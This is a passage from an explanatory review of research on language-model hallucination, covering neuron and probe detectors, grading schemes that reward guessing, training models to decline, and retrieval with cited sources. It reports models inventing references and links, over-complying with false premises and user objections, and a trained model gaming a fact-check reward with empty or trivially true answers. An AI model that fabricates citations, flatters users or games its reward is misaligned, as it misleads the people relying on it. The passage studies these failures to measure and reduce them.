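The neuron search adapts a method that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used in *H-Neurons* to look for neurons associated with hallucination in general. They asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. A classifier like the one above then picked out neurons whose CETT was high on the words of wrong answers. It selected less than 0.1 per cent of neurons in each of six models.

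On new trivia questions, classifiers based on these neurons were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of random neurons. The closest test to an invented reference used questions about things that don't exist, such as the maker of the medicine "volor pri octacap". The selected neurons detected made-up answers with 72 to 97 per cent accuracy in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, their accuracy was only 43 per cent, worse than that of random neurons. In Mistral 7B, random neurons reached 81 per cent, so much of that signal was spread through the network.

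Gao and colleagues also scaled the neurons' activations from zero to three times their normal strength. Stronger activations generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (in one example, that cats have feathers), rely on a misleading passage, give up a correct answer when a user objected, or follow harmful instructions. They interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of accuracy. Over-compliance fits the request "show me more cases" in *Mata* fairly well, but they did not test the models on references. They also found that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons was not enough to control hallucination without making the model less helpful.

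Classifiers trained on the chat models still worked on the corresponding base models, and chat training had changed the selected neurons relatively little, so the tendency seems to begin in pretraining. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found only a small difference between the base and chat versions of Qwen3.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, challenged the claim that such methods locate hallucination in particular neurons, because different neurons can carry nearly the same information. If two thermometers hang in the same room, a method designed to use as few instruments as possible will keep one and discard the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. The thermometer it keeps predicts the temperature well, but the other would have worked about as well.

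They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions. Detection worked again, with AUCs of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions people had typed into a search engine. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method had left out. Resampling the data changed the selection considerably. The top choices of a classifier version that spreads weight over similar neurons included at most a quarter of the original selection.

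Cavus and colleagues' interventions give little support to the idea that these neurons cause errors. If they did, switching them off should raise accuracy, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random ones raised it by 1.8. Cavus and colleagues still see a causal effect because the drops were statistically significant. However, they tested significance against the unchanged model, and the differences from random neurons are too small and irregular to show much. Their scoring may also hide a benefit, since they counted refusals as wrong and a less compliant model might refuse more.

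The critique partly applies to Chen and colleagues. They used a penalty that handles correlated neurons better and kept only neurons that the classifier selected repeatedly, which makes their lists more stable. They did not report how strongly the selected neurons correlate with the rest. Finding different neurons for authors and titles also does not necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ. In Cavus and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on the search-engine questions detected errors in biomedical answers with an AUC of 0.809, although the two sets of selected neurons did not overlap.

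### Flagging invented details during writing

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes to mark invented names, dates and citations as a model produces them. Their prompts ask for long, detailed answers. About 1,000 request references on research topics, and another 500 concern well-known American court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date, number or citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. These labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 agreed with 84 per cent, and when the team planted 904 mistakes in accurate text, the procedure found about 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the correct details.

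The probe scores every token, and a citation or name gets the highest score of any token in it. This suits details like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses hidden states the model already produces.

| Method | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the next-token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Disagreement in meaning between ten continuations | 0.72 | 0.71 |
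| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Probe plus small changes to the model | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The third and fourth rows differ because the best version also trains small additions to the model's weights, which can affect what it writes. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output preserved the quality of the text and barely weakened detection. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes also do better than linear ones on this kind of task.

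The best probes catch about 70 per cent of invented details at a setting that wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct ones. Suppose an answer contains 200 names, dates and citations, of which 40 are invented. Such a probe would flag 28 of the 40, miss 12, and flag 16 correct details. An editor could use the flags to decide what to look up first, but could not rely on them to catch every invented citation before publication.

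Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer and replace it with an admission of ignorance whenever a score passed 0.5. On short factual questions, the share that Llama 3.3 70B attempted fell from 76 to 19 per cent, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 28 to 50 per cent. Wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 per cent of all questions, but right answers also fell by more than half, from about 21 to 10 per cent.

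These probes worked about equally well on people, organisations, dates and other types of detail. So a single direction in the hidden states can help to detect several kinds of error, at least when the training examples include them all. This is consistent with the poor transfer between fields in Qwen2.5 32B, where each probe was trained on only one field, but it makes entirely separate signals less likely. Obeso and colleagues do not give separate results for citations. Their labelling instructions do not mention quotations, so the accuracy of quoted wording remains untested here too.

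The probes also worked on text that other models had written, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In that situation the probe has no access to the hidden states that produced the answer, so it can detect an invented name only from the text and the information stored in its own model.

### Whether the model knows it is inventing

The claim that a model knows it is inventing a reference can mean that an observer could detect the invention from the model's hidden states, that the model uses this information when it writes, or that it can report the invention when asked. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

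Researchers who train probes on labelled examples consistently find a signal, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about errors. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, found no obvious split between hallucinated and other answers when they simply grouped hidden states by similarity, but they used small, older models and an unreliable judge. The signal that probes find is harder to interpret, since a probe may pick up an unlikely surname or a suspicious year as well as a failure of memory.

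Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating, because it names authors consistently for real works and inconsistently for invented ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) takes this to suggest that the model has enough information to avoid the error but doesn't use it while writing. That may go too far. If a model lists different authors in three separate sessions, it hasn't learned who wrote the work, but this doesn't show that it represents that gap internally. Only someone who compares the sessions sees the disagreement. Within a single session, the model may spread its probability over many possible names, which is a related sign, but this doesn't necessarily affect what it writes next.

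Interventions can test whether a model uses such a signal. For names of people and places, they suggest that a familiarity signal influences refusals in some models. For references, the best evidence is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which produced gains of about six references. The experiment also required every answer to contain a fixed number of references with all five fields filled in, which left the model little opportunity to act on any doubt. Even if a model had a usable signal that it didn't know the authors, it would still have had to name some.

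Researchers can test self-report without access to the hidden states, and the results are mixed. GPT-4 did well when Agrawal and colleagues asked it about its own titles, but ChatGPT told Schwartz that *Varghese* was real. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether sentences in their earlier answers contained a hallucination. On short trivia answers the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89, with the larger model doing better. On long answers it was only 0.58 to 0.68, and probes did better on the same sentences. Training the models to answer this question, using the same labels, barely improved their performance. The models therefore could not report much of the information that a probe could read when asked for a "yes" or "no", though Obeso and colleagues think that different training examples, or letting the model reason first, might help.

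## Whether training models to express uncertainty reduces invented specifics

A model may contain a usable sign that its answer is wrong and still give the answer, because training has never made declining worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues see this as the main reason invented facts survive post-training, and they want developers to grade models differently. Several teams have tried other kinds of grading during training, and some of their models gave far fewer wrong answers to short factual questions. None of the teams tested references or quotations.

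### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while declining scores none, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues show that declining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

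"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks, on subjects from graduate-level science to software repair. Nine score every response as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains invented details.

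To show what such scoring hides, Kalai and colleagues use results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a developer's own report on a model's testing). The results are for two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

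The same scoring often serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model answers practice questions and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful uses of this method to train reasoning models reward only the correctness of the final answer. A wrong guess then scores no lower than an admission of ignorance.

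### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the stated threshold. For an answer with a probability p of being right,

average score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer held with 60 per cent confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better to decline and score 0. (The first version of the paper prints the penalty as 2. That would make guessing pay from 67 per cent confidence, below the stated threshold.)

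| Threshold t | Penalty | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine already penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question, because the heavier an unstated penalty is, the more it favors models that abstain over models that guess. They would also build the penalties into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main rankings still reward guessing.

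Telling a model how confident it must be before answering helps only if the model follows the instruction. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Training models to decline

The simplest way to train a model to decline is to fine-tune it on examples in which the right response is "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with two kinds of reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning, they asked the model each training question 256 times, and if it never answered correctly, they changed the training answer to "I don't know".

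For the reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both get −1, so both advantages are zero and training favors neither. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The group's average reward is now −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so declining has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has −1. Under the same rewards, in a group with two correct answers and one "I don't know", declining scores below the average, so training makes it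 less likely.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three others. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B when it answered from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
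| TruthRL reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning removed more than a third of the wrong answers and more than a third of the right ones. Gekhman and colleagues had seen a similar loss when they trained a model to say "I don't know". The loss from fine-tuning also spread to a quite different kind of question, the school maths problems in GSM8K. The original model solved 83.0 per cent of them, while the fine-tuned model solved 2.4 per cent and declined to answer 91.3 per cent. The TruthRL model solved 84.6 per cent.

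The last two rows of the table are good evidence for the incentive argument, because the model, the questions and the algorithm were the same and only the reward differed. With the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped declining altogether. Compared with the original, it gave 4.6 more right answers per hundred questions and 10.2 more wrong ones. With the TruthRL reward, it gave 32.6 fewer wrong answers than the original and only 1.1 fewer right ones. Qwen2.5 7B lost more right answers with TruthRL. Its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent and its right ones from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent, a loss of almost a fifth. Wei and colleagues' claim that TruthRL makes models decline only when they lack the knowledge is therefore too strong for Qwen.

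TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is 2p − 1, so the confidence target is 50 per cent. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for declining, which set the target at 75 and 25 per cent respectively. The results below are for CRAG with search results in the prompt, which is why accuracy is higher.

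| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 50 per cent removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones per hundred questions. Raising it again to 75 per cent removed only 3.6 more wrong answers but 6.1 more right ones, so most of the answers lost in the second step were right. That step would still be worthwhile for someone to whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

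### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to its answer instead of declining. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a number q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. A correct answer given with a confidence of 0.6 earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and a wrong one loses 0.36. Damani and colleagues prove that a model earns most, on average, by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

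Not every penalty for bad forecasts has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50 per cent confidence would score about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would score 0, so the model could gain by giving answers it was sure were wrong.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They trained a comparison model with the usual right-or-wrong reward.

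| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 37 points |
| HotpotQA | With Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points |
| Six other sets | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Six other sets | With Brier score | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward barely reduced the number of correct answers, and it made the model's stated confidence match its accuracy far more closely, although the gap between them on unfamiliar tests is still large, at 21 points. The other test sets cover short factual questions, science, common sense and maths. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

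However, this reward still favours guessing over giving no answer. When the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, p, the average reward is p², which is above zero for any guess that could be right. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right, stated with 5 per cent confidence, scores 0.0025 on average, while giving no answer at zero confidence scores zero. The trained model accordingly still answered, and about 38 per cent of its answers on HotpotQA were wrong.

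The labels also separated right from wrong answers only moderately, with an AUC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets. A model that is right 62 per cent of the time could close the calibration gap by stating 62 per cent confidence after every answer, but this would not help anyone find the errors.

### Rewards from retrieved text

Biographies and other long answers contain many facts, so they can't be graded against a single right answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, graded whole responses against web pages. They took real user prompts that call for checkable facts and stored up to ten relevant pages for each. During training, a larger model compared every response with the most relevant passages from those pages. The response scored 1 if the larger model found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. A separate penalty kept the trained model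 close to its original token probabilities.

After this training, Qwen3 8B wrote much shorter biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. About three-quarters of the false claims disappeared, although more than a third of the remaining claims were still false.

The same model also learned to decline short questions. On PopQA, a question set covering many obscure entities, it declined to answer 55.2 per cent. Wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per cent of all questions, and right answers fell from about 20 to 18 per cent. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the model to guess anyway, it was right as often as before training, so the training had not made it less able to answer.

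A model can avoid contradictions by stating hardly any facts. When the team weakened the penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model produced short, uninformative responses that earned the full reward. Giving partial credit for the share of claims that the pages supported led the model to fill its answers with trivially true statements. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward.

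This reward has a more serious gap for references. The larger model checks only for contradictions, and no web page is likely to contradict a citation of a nonexistent paper or a quotation that an author never wrote. An invented reference could therefore earn the full reward, while a citation of a real, well-known paper with the wrong year might earn nothing. To reduce fabricated references this way, developers would have to withhold the reward unless a search confirmed that the work exists.

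### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to penalise guessing. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A revised version, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. The company calculates

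hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, with the rest being questions it declined or answered in part. Artificial Analysis gives these rates for models at their highest effort settings in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard and in two announcements of new OpenAI models, one in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and one in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

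| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Revised | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Revised | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Revised | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this did not lower its overall accuracy, which was 4 percentage points higher. The rise from 51 to 59 per cent between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 may be due to the change in questions.

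The hallucination rate leaves out everything the model got right, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of its answers are wrong. The leaderboard also gives a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October results, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, another leading model, had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which imply that it was right on about 59 per cent of the questions and wrong on about 5 per cent.

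Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable is more accurate, but Carbon wins by 54 to 46 if each error cancels a right answer. With the 3-point penalty per error for a 75 per cent target, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on the leaderboard in September was 1 per cent, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

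Grading has also changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10 per cent of its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent on not hallucinating. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly and declines the rest. If it guessed on the remaining 40 per cent and was right one time in ten, its accuracy would rise by 4 points, but its hallucination rate would go from 0 to 100 per cent. If the weights apply directly to these scores, the model would gain 0.4 points on the index for accuracy and lose 5 for hallucination.

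That is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since developers advertise their position in this ranking. When Google returned to the top three laboratories in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the gain partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis (2026) has gone further in its Decision Index, a separate ranking of models that make decisions, where it now scores each answer on confidence as well as correctness.

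The tests can't show which kind of training produced a low rate. Each question also has one answer, so a rate of 4 per cent on AA-Omniscience does not mean that Gemini 4 Argon invents 4 per cent of its references.

### From short answers to references and quotations

Naser's audit comes closest to testing this on references. GPT-5-mini, which is closely related to the model that declined half of the SimpleQA questions, gave fewer references than most models and had a low failure rate. We would expect this if a tendency to decline carried over from short questions. But the full GPT-5 did much worse in *GhostCite*, where every prompt required a fixed number of references. A model that tends to decline may do so less when it is told to give a set number of references.

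The meaning of a confidence score depends on what counts as correct. In the earlier example of a paper on harbour sediments, the model had a 65 per cent chance of getting the authors, journal and year right, but only a 13 per cent chance of getting the whole entry right. A stated confidence of 13 per cent in the whole entry would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader could not tell from it that the authors were probably right and the DOI probably wrong. If the grader checked only whether the title exists, the model could be well calibrated and still state high confidence in references whose DOIs were wrong half the time.

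Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful response that meets a confidence threshold. At 60 per cent, that would be a citation with the authors, journal and year, but without the pages and DOI. Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward comes closest to teaching this, because a model can improve its chances of being rewarded by dropping one doubtful detail and keeping the rest. The shorter biographies suggest that models can learn this, at least with facts about people.

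A model that is unsure of a quotation's exact wording can drop the quotation marks and paraphrase. At a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, for example, it should paraphrase if it has a 55 per cent chance of getting the wording right. The reader would lose little if the model remembers the meaning. Teaching this would require a grader that compares each quotation with the original text, and none of the training experiments used one.

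Hedges also get lost when users copy citations into a bibliography, which has no place for a chatbot's warning that it is unsure. A hedge helps only readers who see it, look up the reference and, unlike Schwartz, omit the reference if they can't find it.

Declining avoids this problem but makes the model less useful, mainly to people who ask about obscure subjects. Even the best model that Smith and colleagues tested did poorly on rural school dropout, for example, and a model that declined whenever it was unsure would list few sources on that topic or none. An empty list is safer than an invented one, though the user might wrongly conclude that nobody has written on the subject.

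### Whether better grading is enough

Kalai and colleagues call the change in grading a "straightforward fix". They argue that it can be much easier for a model to judge whether it knows an answer than to know the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. In their view, models guess because grading rewards it, and the TruthRL experiments support this for short questions.

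Better benchmarks may not be enough, because developers also train models on general ratings of quality, which can reward invention even when no answer is scored right or wrong. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 8B on a language model's ratings of overall quality. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. When the team corrected the factual error in one response, its score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Such ratings seem to favour detail over accuracy, and a penalty on benchmark questions would not change that.

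Grading also can only make a model act on the imperfect signals it already has. The AUC of 0.68 for stated confidence and the right answers lost at the 75 per cent threshold suggest that models often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The problem may be worse in long texts, since Obeso and colleagues found that models were much poorer at identifying their own errors in long answers than in short ones.

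Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories for a long answer with many claims, some more harmful than others. They also note that a model that attached a probability to everything would write sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." They add that even when a model has access to search, ordinary grading still rewards guessing if the search finds nothing useful.

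The right threshold also depends on the use. Somebody collecting ideas for a reading list may welcome a reference that is 60 per cent likely to exist, but a lawyer filing a brief needs something close to certainty. At t = 0.99 a wrong answer loses 99 points, and few references from memory would be worth giving. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would match the real harm, which varies too much between users for a benchmark to capture. They propose stating the threshold in the prompt instead, which would let the lawyer ask for more caution than someone compiling a reading list. This would work only if the model's confidence were reliable close to 100 per cent, and a developer needs hundreds of checked references to distinguish 99 per cent accuracy from 95 per cent.

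## What changes when the model is given sources

Retrieval can help a user who needs a reference the model never learned, whereas training the model to decline does not. With retrieval, the model can work from documents in its context. A model that can cite only documents from a fixed collection almost never invents papers, but it often still cites papers that don't support what it has written.

### From a question to a cited answer

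OpenScholar, a research assistant for scientific literature, is a useful example because its makers published all its parts. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes splitting 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and attaching the paper's title to each block. A small network then turned each of the more than 230 million resulting passages into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings.

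When a user asks a question, the same network turns it into an embedding, and the software finds the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A common way to measure closeness is to multiply the two embeddings number by number and add the products. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one at (1, 0), so the first passage would rank higher. OpenScholar also runs a keyword search in a scholarly index and a web search limited to academic sites.

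The embedding search is fast but rough, because the network processed the passages without the question as input. A second network therefore processes the question together with each candidate passage and scores the passage's relevance. The software puts the best five or ten passages in the context, each with a number. The language model writes a draft that cites passages by number, comments on the draft, and revises it. If a comment identifies missing information, the software can search again. Finally, the model looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds citations from the passages it has.

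The paper has since appeared in *Nature*. Ai2, which built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, says in its announcement *Now in Nature* (2026) that the project led to the report-writing feature in its newer assistant, Asta.

### Copying instead of recalling

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieval to an open-book exam. If a user asks for the year of an obscure case, the software looks up the case first, so the year is in the context when the model answers.

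Copying is easier than recall because attention heads can carry a token from the supplied text to the place where the model is writing. A model can therefore repeat a page number it never saw in training. The advantage compounds with the length of a quotation because every token has to be right.

Numbered citations make the task easier still. The model writes only "[3]", and the software fills in the authors, title and DOI from its records. The model can choose the wrong number, but it can't misspell an author's name or invent a journal. A tool that lets the model write out the reference itself loses this protection, as Rao and Callison-Burch's test of models with web search showed.

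### Real papers that don't support the claim

Asai and colleagues compared OpenScholar with models that answered literature questions from memory and listed papers as sources. The table shows the share of listed papers that did not exist.

| System | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, from memory | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 78.7% | 94.8% |
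| OpenScholar with a trained 8B model | 0% | 0% |

The design almost guarantees the zeros, because every number points to a passage from a real paper. The rates for models answering without sources are higher than those in most of the audits described earlier, probably in part because the questions were specialised and the models date from 2024.

Asai and colleagues also measured whether the citations supported the text. Recall here is the share of statements needing a citation that have adequate ones, and precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are necessary. They combined the two as

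F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On four sets of questions that require several papers to answer, recall is 60 per cent and precision is 40 per cent, which gives an F1 of 48 per cent.

| System | Computer science | Mixed sciences | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with simple retrieval | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
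| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B in OpenScholar | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |

Missing and redundant citations also lower the score, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half of the citations are wrong. The scoring is also strict, because it treats each sentence separately and doesn't count support from citations in neighbouring sentences. Even so, a system that cites only real papers is still far from citing reliably.

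Retrieval changes which errors are common, but it does not create the problem of unsupported citations. GPT-4o's computer science answers cited 5.7 papers on average, of which only about 1.2 existed. Asai and colleagues found that most of the real papers cited from memory did not support the claim. OpenScholar's small model gave 9.7 citations per answer, all to real papers. The paper doesn't report this model's precision separately, but if half of those citations didn't support their claims, each answer would contain nearly five unsupported citations. That would be more than the number of real papers GPT-4o cited per answer from memory, even though each citation would be much more likely to support its claim.

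The quality of a model's answers and citations depends on which passages it receives and how many. Without the second network that ranks passages, the small model's citation score in computer science fell from 47.9 to 28.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 39.5 to 22.9. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave better answers with ten passages than with five, but beyond ten its answers and citations both got worse, even though all the passages fitted easily into its context. A version trained for the task handled up to 20.

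Experts preferred answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o to answers written by other experts 70 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about the citations, because the experts who explained their choices mentioned coverage more often than citations (29 per cent against 9). Experts may prefer a thorough answer even if some of its references don't support the text.

### Invented web addresses

Commercial chatbots search the open web, and their makers seldom explain how a link gets into an answer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested whether the links work in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They checked the answers that eight models with web search and two deep research agents gave to 100 research questions. Deep research agents run many searches and write a long report.

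Their software requested every address. If it got an error, it looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. An archived copy meant the page had once existed, so the link was stale. If there was no copy, they counted the address as hallucinated.

| System | Links | Dead links | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
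| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The hallucinated links suggest that a system can search the web and still write some addresses from memory or guesswork. GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models with search together produced about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. If the links had come from real search results, at least a few would probably have been old pages that had since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suspect that some deep research agents also combine the addresses of pages they have found into new ones, but they could not see inside any of the systems.

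They call their figures lower bounds, which is doubtful. Many real pages never enter the archive, and the method counts those as hallucinated once they go offline. This makes the figures too high, while other choices, such as not counting pages that block automated visitors, may make them too low.

Their claim that deep research agents hallucinate more than ordinary search models also depends mostly on one product. Together, the two agents hallucinated 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight search models. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower hallucination rate than every search model except Anthropic's two. Running more searches does not by itself seem to cause hallucinated links.

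A second test used 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0 per cent in mathematics to 17.4 per cent in medicine. In this test the addresses came from the data each company's search tool returned, so they may include pages the answer didn't cite. The results may reflect outdated search indexes more than invented addresses.

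To correct such errors, the team wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that makes the same two checks and classifies each link as live, stale, probably hallucinated or unknown. They let three models use it while answering 435 of the expert questions, so the models could replace any links that failed.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
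| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These are large improvements, but the final column counts only links that the program could confirm as dead. It left 10 to 20 per cent of the links unclassified, mostly because sites blocked it. When the team opened 600 unclassified links from the earlier test in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. If the same share applies here, roughly another 1 to 2 per cent of each model's links are dead.

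The method also depends on the model acting on the results. GPT-5-nano, a small model, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction. Of its final links, 7.5 per cent were broken.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. A model could pass the check by replacing an invented address with any live page on the subject. The team did not test how often this happened, but they cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences. Those products are old, but the audit shows how large the gap can be between providing a working link and providing one that supports the answer.

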